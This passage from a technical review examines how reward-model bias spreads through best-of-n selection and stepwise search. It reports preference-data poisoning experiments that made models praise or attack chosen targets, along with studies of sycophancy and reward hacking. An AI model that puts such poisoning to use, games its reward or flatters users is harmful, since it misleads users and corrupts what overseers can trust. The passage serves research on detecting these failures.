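The most dramatic results come from *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether an outsider who contributes to a public preference dataset could make a language model praise or criticize a chosen target. It covered 24 cases, combining six targets (including Coca-Cola, Shell and refugees), two sentiments and two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of Reddit answers. The altered examples amounted to between 1 and 5 percent of the original data and favoured answers that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment.

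In each round, an 11-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 candidates per prompt, the biased reward model chose one, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers. They counted a case as a success if the intended mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10 percent after the third. Of the 24 cases, 18 succeeded. In ten cases, all with positive sentiment, at least 95 percent of answers mentioned the target by the end, whatever the user had asked about.

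An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the bias. On unaltered comparisons, the biased reward models agreed with human choices about 72 percent of the time on the assistant dataset and 73 percent on the Reddit dataset, the same as reward models trained on clean data.

The table shows five of the cases. The second column gives how often the reward model scored an answer with the intended mention higher than the original preferred answer. The other columns give the share of answers with the intended mention.

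| Case | Reward model's preference | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive (assistant) | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Shell, negative (assistant) | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Shell, positive (Reddit) | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Refugees, positive (Reddit) | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Coca-Cola, positive (Reddit) | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

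#### Comparison with the log-odds rule

On the assistant dataset, the three rounds added 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 to the log-odds of negative mentions of Shell. The breeding calculation predicts near-constant growth like this if retraining restores the variation in scores each time. The log-odds of positive mentions of Shell on the Reddit dataset rose by 2.5, then 0.7, then 0.3. This slowing growth is closer to the calculation in which the model reproduces past winners exactly, though something else about the Reddit data could have slowed it.

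With 32 candidates and normal scores, a gain of 1.4 per round requires a bonus of about 0.8 standard deviations if the retrained model fully inherits the winners' share, and a larger bonus if it inherits only part of it. The dramatic cases therefore show the effect of repeated selection on a large bias, and they are not evidence that a slight bias can take over in three rounds.

The Coca-Cola case looks more like a slight bias. The log-odds of a positive mention rose by an average of 0.23 per round, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.11. After three rounds, the share of positive mentions had almost doubled but was still only 6 percent.

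That case also shows that a pairwise preference is a poor measure of the size of a bonus. Positive mentions of Coca-Cola on the Reddit dataset and of refugees on the assistant dataset began at nearly the same share, and the reward models preferred them in 94.0 and 95.4 percent of comparisons. The Coca-Cola mentions ended at 6.1 percent and the refugee mentions at 99.7 percent.

Part of the reason may be that the pairwise test used answers written by a more capable language model. A reward model could have preferred those answers for their style as well as for the name. On the Reddit dataset, even clean reward models preferred these answers to the originals 65 percent of the time. Replacing the target with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, reduced the biased reward models' preference by an average of only 14 points on the Reddit dataset and 24 on the assistant dataset.

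Length is another possible confound. On the assistant dataset, the biased reward models preferred the altered answer 88 percent of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have picked it 77 percent of the time. On the Reddit dataset the figures were 90 and 57 percent, so length explains little of the preference there.

#### The two thresholds

Baumgärtner and colleagues report that success required the reward model to prefer the altered answers at least 82.8 percent of the time. However, one case, negative mentions of Coca-Cola on the assistant dataset, succeeded at 71.4 percent, and three others failed above the threshold, including another Coca-Cola case at 94.0 percent. The threshold fits most of the 24 cases, but it does not separate harmless biases from harmful ones.

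The second threshold is a base rate of 5.3 percent. Every case in which the intended mention started above that rate succeeded, but six of the 18 successful cases started below it. In one of those six, negative mentions of Planned Parenthood on the assistant dataset rose from 2.4 to 75.2 percent.

It is also unclear whether 5.3 percent is a true base rate. The paper describes the starting shares as the rate at which the fine-tuned model wrote such answers, but elsewhere it describes them as shares of top-ranked answers. Altered answers made up 2.3 percent of the fine-tuning data for the assistant dataset and 5.1 percent for the Reddit dataset, so a starting share of 31 percent is easier to explain if the answers had been selected from 32 candidates. In that case, the real base rates and the threshold were both lower.

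#### The separate roles of the two models

The researchers altered the fine-tuning data as well as the reward model's data, so the language model already wrote the intended mentions before any selection. If they had altered only the reward model's data, most base rates would probably have been close to zero. Even a strongly biased reward model would then have had almost no mentions to select, and the first round of retraining would have had few to train on.

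To isolate the reward model's effect, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the same candidates. At the start and after the first round, it picked few answers that mentioned the target, although some candidates did and the biased reward model preferred them. It began to choose them only when most candidates mentioned the target. The early growth in mentions therefore depended on the biased reward model's choices. By the later rounds, the base model had changed so much that replacing the reward model could no longer remove the mentions.

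This test did not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so it does not show whether the mentions would have disappeared over further rounds. The language model and reward models were also versions of FLAN-T5, from 2022, which is older than the Llama 3 models, from 2024, that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Length bias that nobody planted

Reward models trained on ordinary data can be used to test whether natural biases behave like planted ones. In *RRM*, an ordinary reward model chose answers averaging 3,072 characters when picking from 8 candidates and 2,992 when picking from 64. The version with extra training data chose answers averaging 1,770 characters in both cases, so the ordinary model's choices were about 70 percent longer.

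However, the winner's average length fell slightly between 8 and 64 candidates. Under the formula for jointly normal length and score, its extra length should have grown by about 65 percent, because the expected maximum rises from 1.42 to 2.34. The relationship between length and score is probably not linear at the top of the ranking, where further length may no longer raise the score. A length bias measured at one value of n can therefore be a poor guide to the bias at another.

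The effect can also be small. In the five-candidate test in *PIKA*, the chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, so the chosen answers were 7.5 percent longer. Even when the reward model has a moderate preference for length, selection can add little length if the candidates for a prompt are about equally long.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a more complicated case, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is also a worse answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that, other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

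They then sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Two kinds of sycophancy became less common as n increased: changing a factual answer to fit the user's stated belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Selection made both forms of sycophancy rarer, but they remained more common than under a comparison reward model, which was the same model with a request for truthful answers added to its input. The original reward model therefore seems to have rewarded agreement somewhat. Sycophantic candidates probably became rarer because their errors lowered their scores more than agreeing raised them.

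Reinforcement learning with the same reward model gave a different result. During training, the language model repeated the user's mistakes more often and gave more feedback that flattered the user's opinion of a text. The two tests also used different starting models and prompts, so it is not clear which difference reversed the trend.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Choosing among them with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy on average, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen answers still agreed with the user. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25 percent. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the candidates included a truthful answer but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

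*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition that fits these mixed results. Best-of-n makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring candidates, which is the covariance condition from the Price equation. Weak optimization by training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user. The paper finds that this holds for a nontrivial fraction of prompts in benchmark datasets, so the direction of the effect can differ between prompts.

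Measurements on newer language models also suggest that reward models don't cause all sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families through their training stages. On questions about arithmetic and medicine, preference training reduced one form of sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 3.3 points in OLMo 3. All three families ended up more sycophantic than their base models, which suggests that other training stages are the main source.

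### Newer reward models

Reward models have become much less susceptible to style since 2024. In the hard section of the RM-Bench benchmark, a reward model must choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one with a more appealing style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores showing that an older 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series chose the correct answer 49.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A newer one of the same size scored 86.5 percent, and a version trained on a much larger set of comparisons scored 93.5 percent.

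The newer series' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8 percent, so size still matters. Length bias also remains. A length correction that Fein and colleagues fitted to recent Skywork reward models changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10 percent, but in one case it changed the scores of long answers by up to 20 percent.

These measurements cover scores, not how often a style appears among best-of-n winners. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) does include best-of-n tests, in which accuracy improved with n for every model in the series except the 1.7-billion-parameter one on GPQA. But a reward model that rarely prefers a wrong answer for its style may still use style to choose between two correct ones.

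Reward models are also vulnerable through their training data. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) altered a small share of the preference labels used to train reward models based on Llama 3.2. The resulting models were much worse at judging safety but almost as good as before at judging ordinary chat. The experiment did not use the models to select answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another feature. It recommends testing such methods under best-of-n or further training, with at least two base models, and recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

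## Measurements of true quality as selection gets harder

The experiments with planted biases mainly counted how often a favoured feature appeared. Other studies measured true quality, using either a gold reward model or questions with checkable answers. Their results differ on how often overoptimization occurs, mostly because they used different tasks, models and numbers of candidates.

### The scaling law for best-of-n

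Tracing quality over thousands of candidates would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote the candidates, a proxy chose the winner, and the gold model scored it.

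The average gold score rose at first and then fell as n grew. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The base model's average score is set to zero. α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly losses offset that gain. The researchers chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the result well in a later experiment with up to 60,000.

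The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. To convert d into a number of candidates n, set the usual formula for KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, equal to d². For large n, this gives n ≈ e^(d² + 1). The table uses round values of d to show the scale, not values fitted to a particular reward model.

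| Peak at d | KL divergence at the peak | Candidates at the peak | Candidates at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 147 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 nats | 25 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 147 | 24 million |
| 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 200 billion |

The peak in true quality is broad when measured in candidates. If it lies at 147 candidates, a developer who generates 22,000 still keeps three quarters of the maximum gain. Six candidates would give the same gain with a tiny fraction of the computation.

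The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and single questions can look very different. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" when it had 10 candidates, an answer about a tornado when it had 100, and one about a pothole when it had 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48, so "true quality" in this experiment includes the gold model's own mistakes.

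### Larger reward models, more data and reinforcement learning

Both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell. If β halves while α stays the same, the peak moves twice as far out and the maximum gain doubles. For example, a peak at 6 candidates would then move to 147.

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially. A larger base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

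Gao and colleagues also trained the base model against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these results, with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and to reach the point of decline. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how far different methods have overoptimized.

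### Noise, unfamiliar answers and a fixed bonus

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error, one of which is random noise in the proxy score. If quality and noise are independent and normal with equal variance, the winner's expected quality is above average by half as much as its proxy score is. Noise of this kind makes quality rise more slowly but can't make it fall, so they connect it with α.

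"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in true quality, and hence the coefficient β, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in training, and the reward model might keep favoring length beyond the point where it helps. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment did not vary this kind of error separately from noise in the reward model's scores. Noise that is heavy-tailed or depends on quality could also produce a decline.

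Unlike noise, a fixed bonus for lists consistently favours one style. Ordinary lists get the bonus as well as unfamiliar ones, even when there are only two candidates.

Its effect on quality is also different. Suppose again that quality and noise are normal and each accounts for half the variance of the score before the bonus. Then

expected quality at winning score s = ½ × (s − δ × share of lists at s)

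By the log-odds rule, the share of lists rises by at most δ/4 for each unit of s, so expected quality keeps rising with the score as long as δ is below 2. Even if every winner is a list, a bonus of 0.5 lowers quality by only 0.25 standard deviations of the score, relative to an unbiased winner with the same score. A slight bonus lowers the quality curve slightly but doesn't bend it downwards, so it has no equivalent of β.

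The closest category in the paper is "causal Goodhart", in which the proxy learns to reward a feature, such as length, that merely correlates with quality. Gao and colleagues expect this error to look much like noise in their measurements. If the gold model also rewards length, the gold score might not reveal the error, because extra length would raise that score too.

Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model on new comparisons collected between rounds of reinforcement learning reduces the losses associated with β but not those associated with α.

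### How training data limits the gain

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the maximum gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In its theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the KL divergence allowed, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

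The first limit, K, is the familiar limit on how far selection can move the answers. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In the model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so a selector can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. This limit grows very slowly with M. If every answer is relevant, it is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000.

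The theoretical model behind the formula assumes that reward models can't generalize from one answer to similar ones. Real reward models can, so the paper also tests the formula experimentally. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

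For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. Formulas based on √M and M explained 80.3 and 57.1 percent, respectively. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. When random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels, the fits were slightly looser but still explained around 95 percent of the variation.

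These results support a plateau in true quality more directly than a decline. The formula gives an upper limit on the achievable gain, but it doesn't show what happens to quality as a developer keeps adding candidates. In the paper's mathematical construction, the proxy score is an answer's expected quality given the comparisons, so stronger selection on it can only raise expected quality or leave it unchanged.

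The experimental fits use only the highest point of each curve, so they can't establish the shape of the decline. The paper also plots whole curves for four amounts of training data, but does not report how far quality falls after the peak. It therefore adds a rule for how much selection can improve quality, while the evidence for the shape of the decline still comes mainly from Gao and colleagues.

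### Checked answers with 32 candidates

Gui and colleagues measured correctness directly, using a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations in total. The tasks were competition mathematics, advanced science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. For each combination, they compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the average for all 32.

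In 59 combinations, the top four answers were at least as accurate as the average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming:

| Reward model | How often it ranks a correct program above a wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
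| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus met the researchers' statistical test for a rise followed by a fall. The last four models in the table scored the wrong program higher more often than not, so from the start, selecting by their scores was worse than picking at random. That is a serious failure but not overoptimization in the usual sense. By the strict definition, overoptimization occurred in one combination out of 65.

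The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. For Eurus, the loss was 1.1 points on programs by a Llama 3 model and 17.8 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. With the other five reward models, too, the top four programs were better than average for some language models and worse than average for others.

Style may have helped some wrong programs rank highly. Wrong programs near the top of the ranking were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to include a description of the function and to come with an explanation outside the code. These are correlations, so style may not have caused the high scores. As a control, Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer that rewards verbosity, and its top four answers were less accurate than average on all five tasks.

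A second experiment used up to 256 candidates on two sets of mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given the question and answer in the normal format. One of them, Tulu 3, declined on the harder set when given only the answers. Its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question in the normal chat format. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused the decline, which would fit Gao and colleagues' explanation of β.

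### Thousands of candidates per problem

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. In 71 percent of cases, correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy in all these cases would eventually collapse as the number of sampled answers grew.

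Even so, overall accuracy kept rising for the four reward models in the table. The last three columns cover only cases where the researchers found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 36.4% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
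| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.1% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RB2) | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% |

An average can thus improve while accuracy on some problems collapses. But the researchers chose these problems because they showed reward hacking, so the size of the collapse is hard to interpret. The steepest fall also comes when n is close to the size of the pool. With 8,192 draws from 10,000 answers, most simulated selections include the highest-scoring answer, so accuracy on a problem depends heavily on whether that answer is right.

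### Is overoptimization the rule?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states a common view that accuracy levels off or falls beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates because the reward model's errors dominate the selection. Khalaf and colleagues go further and call the rise and fall "inevitable", although their theorem allows steady improvement.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found evidence of a decline at these budgets in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sampled up to 512 answers from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and selected among them with a reward model trained on the OASST dataset. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice, so 1.7 percent is far worse than guessing. Some of the chosen answers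 were probably in a form that the automatic grader couldn't read.

In this study, true quality on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two small Skywork reward models. Gui and colleagues tested one of them, with 1 billion parameters, on the same problems and found no clear decline. They used a different base model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and stopped at 256 candidates. The same reward model can therefore give different results on the same task.

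The number of candidates explains part of the disagreement. Mistakes confined to the top 0.1 percent of the ranking can affect 3 percent of winners with 32 candidates, 40 percent with 512, and nearly all with 60,000.

The task matters because wrong answers are more convincing in some subjects than in others. Yano and colleagues' formula roughly estimates the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up. Using their reported averages for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and answers by Llama 3, the formula gives about 120 candidates on GSM8K and tens of thousands on MATH, a harder set. The exact numbers aren't reliable because the formula assumes normal scores and is very sensitive to small differences in spread.

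Gao and colleagues also found that β was higher for the very small proxy reward models they tested. But a large reward model does not guarantee good selection, as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model's results on Python show.

How much selection improves accuracy depends on the base model. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), accuracy stopped improving at a small n with a strong base model but kept rising with a weaker one. The weaker model often produced no correct answer in a small set, so a larger set was more likely to contain one for the reward model to select.

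Overoptimization was rare with 32 candidates, and with several hundred it depended on the combination of models and task, so the measurements don't show that it is the norm at ordinary budgets. But most of the evidence that it is rare comes from questions with checkable answers. For open-ended chat, where preferences for length and formatting matter most, the main evidence comes from gold models, which may share the proxy's biases.

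### Style changes behind a flat quality curve

The selected answers can keep changing even where the quality curve is flat. Suppose the gold score follows the formula of Gao and colleagues and peaks at 147 candidates. Its gain then stays within about 6 percent of the maximum between 25 and 1,400 candidates. If 1 percent of candidates have a particular feature, the highest possible share of winners with that feature rises from 22 percent to almost 100 percent over the same range. The actual share depends on how large a bonus the reward model gives the feature, but a change in that share would be hard to detect from the gold score alone.

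Tests of correctness can completely miss a rise in the share of lists, because they give all correct answers the same score. In the earlier table for normal scores, with a bonus of 0.5, the share of lists among the winners rose from 21 percent with about 27 candidates to 31 percent with about 450. If all the winners were correct, accuracy would be identical in both cases. To detect the rise, a developer would have to count lists among the candidates and the winners at each n.

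## Experiments on search over partial answers and actions

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that when a program searches over partial answers, the reward model influences the search as well as the final choice. Whether a small bias adds up over the search's repeated selections depends on the kind of feature the bias favours.

### Beam search and tree search on one problem

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution that beam search found to a conversion problem. The problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. A process reward model scored each step by estimating how likely the base model was to reach the right answer from there.

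| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 dap is 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| 1 yap is 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| A remark that these values will give the answer | 0.31 |
| 42 baps is 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps is 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
| "And that is our final answer." | 0.90 |

Suppose a beam search program works with four partial solutions at a time. The base model writes four first steps. Two are correct conversions, with scores of 0.21 and 0.20, and two invert a ratio and score below 0.10. The program keeps the top two and has the base model write two continuations of each, making four partial solutions again. It scores these, keeps two, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Snell and colleagues then add up the scores of the finished solutions that share an answer and return the answer with the highest total.

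Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search can return to a step it has dropped. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes a version in which the program walks from the question to a promising partial solution, sometimes preferring one it has rarely tried. It adds possible next steps, has the base model finish the solution, and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every step on that path and starts another walk. If the conversion of daps to yaps keeps leading to low-scoring solutions, later walks will tend to take a different first step.

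### The arithmetic of selection at every step

The simplest stepwise procedure keeps only one partial answer. If an answer has 20 steps and the program picks the best of 4 candidates for each step, it draws 80 partial samples and scores each one. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the expected number of selections times the usual bound for best-of-n. That bound is 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, so 20 steps can move the output by up to 12.7 nats. Best-of-80 also uses 80 scores, but it can move the output by at most 3.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 900,000 candidates for its bound to reach 12.7 nats.

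The two methods differ even more in how much they can raise the probability of a single answer. Best-of-80 can make an answer at most 80 times as probable. Stepwise selection can make each step at most 4 times as probable, so over 20 steps it can make a whole answer up to 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, times as probable. Its limit is so much higher because 4 options at each of 20 steps define 4^20 possible paths, and the program rules out most of them without generating them.

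This comparison fixes the number of scores but not the amount of text. Eighty single steps contain only as much text as 4 complete answers, and best-of-4 has a bound of 0.64 nats.

The calculation assumes that every answer has 20 steps and that the base model writes the 4 candidates independently, given the steps so far. The results are upper limits. If the base model writes nearly the same step every time, as it might for simple arithmetic, selection changes very little. A beam search that keeps several partial answers needs a different calculation.

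*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the bound to an experiment in which the program chose among candidate blocks of 16 tokens (word fragments). The bound was 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block, 9.4 with 4 and 27.7 with 16. For a single choice among 16 complete answers, the bound is 1.84 nats.

### Features that recur and features that appear once

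KL divergence can be large without any particular feature having become common. Suppose the word "clearly", which can recur at every step, occurs in 10 percent of steps and adds half a standard deviation to a step's score, and the rest of the score is normally distributed. Choosing the best of 4 candidates at each step raises the share to 15 percent, so a 20-step answer contains the word three times on average instead of twice. If the word adds only 0.1 standard deviations, the average rises from 2 to 2.19.

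The share stays at that level from step to step unless one use makes the next more likely. Language models tend to continue patterns in their own text, so the true effect could be larger.

Even so, stepwise selection favours a recurring feature more than selection at the end does. Suppose the score of a complete answer is the sum of its step scores. With the bonus of 0.1, stepwise selection adds 0.19 uses of the feature per answer, while best-of-80 adds about 0.10 and best-of-4 adds 0.04. Random variation is √20, or about 4.5, times as large in a 20-step total as in one step's score, so the bonus matters less in the total.

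The result reverses for a feature that needs to appear only once, such as a brand name. Suppose 1 percent of the base model's answers mention the brand, and the mention is equally likely at any step, whatever came before. If none of the 80 candidate steps mentions the brand, neither does the final answer. Those 80 steps are no more likely to include a mention than 4 complete answers are, so the search can return an answer that mentions the brand at most 3.9 percent of the time, the same ceiling as for best-of-4. The ceiling for best-of-80 is 55 percent.

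Some features depend on several steps in a row. For example, 10 percent of answers might turn to shopping advice, and 10 percent of those might go on to name the brand. The base rate is still 1 percent, but selection at both steps can raise each share to at most 34 percent, and so the overall rate to at most 12 percent. It can reach that ceiling only if the reward model favours the turn to shopping as well as the brand.

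### Beam search against best-of-n in 2024

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 high-school competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and budgets of up to 256 samples. Beam search was clearly more accurate with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-n.

The results varied with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them, then ran both methods with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n, and on the hardest level neither method made much progress.

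Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the process reward model already scores most steps correctly, so more search mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder problems the base model rarely finds a correct solution on its own, and guidance helps more than the bias hurts. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary bias and difficulty separately.

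They also tested lookahead search, in which the base model writes up to three further steps before the current one is scored. It generally did worse than the other methods with the same budget. This result is weaker evidence of over-selection than it seems, because the extra steps use part of the budget and leave fewer samples to choose from.

The over-selected answers either ended in repetitive steps with little information or were only one or two steps long. The daps solution, for example, reaches 40 and then repeats that it is finished, and most of these remarks score about 0.9. The process reward model may score these remarks highly because a remark with no content can't introduce an error. The answer is still correct, so a test of accuracy would not detect this filler. The paper prints examples of such answers but does not report how common they were.

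### Later tests of search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led plain repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. The guided search had fallen behind by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH set, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

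To find the cause, they took partial solutions from failed searches and had the base model complete each one several times. A partial solution counted as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failures, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and dropped all of them. This analysis used a related kind of scorer, trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer.

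However, coverage is an unfavourable measure for search because solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them may include only a few different attempts. A user who receives one answer cares about its accuracy, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

Cinquin and colleagues compared best-of-8 with search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent accuracy, two versions of beam search averaged 71.8 and 71.9 percent, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2 percent. None of the search methods differed significantly from best-of-8, although all generated considerably more text. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not help a search that kept only the best next step.

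One reason is that scores are less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to discard partial solutions based on the early scores, while best-of-n can use the later ones because it chooses among finished solutions.

Search still helps in some settings. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At each step, the program kept up to 4 of 16 partial solutions. When it ranked them with a process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sample. When it instead ranked them by how predictable their text was to the language model, accuracy was flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two.

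They explain the difference with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

Δ is the gap in quality between correct and wrong steps, and σ is the size of the scorer's random error. The formula gives 16 candidates when Δ/σ is 2.33. It assumes normal errors of equal size and exactly one correct candidate, and it estimates roughly when the best wrong candidate starts to outscore the correct one on average. Picking the highest-scoring candidate still finds the correct one more often than a random pick would, so selection is not harmful at that point. Independent normal errors can't reverse the gains from selection, so the losses must have another cause, such as a bias toward predictable text even when it is wrong.

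In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by a process reward model was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that beam search can have an advantage over best-of-n when the base model's own probabilities guide the pruning and the external reward model scores only complete answers. The reward model's bias can then affect only the choice among complete answers, although the base model's probabilities may have biases of their own.

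### What process reward models get wrong

A search can follow a bad path only if the process reward model scores some wrong step above the right ones. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that one Qwen model accepted 95 percent of correct steps on a benchmark but also 69 percent of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data. In a widely used set, 73 percent of the labelled steps are correct but only 14 percent of the complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error.

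Those rates leave little room for improvement. Suppose the base model gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time, never recovers from a mistake, and continues from any step the reward model accepts. Even with unlimited candidates, selection raises the chance of a correct step only from 90 to 92.5 percent, and the chance of a fully correct solution from 12 to 21 percent. Real scores are graded, so a program can also rank the accepted steps, which could make the result better or worse.

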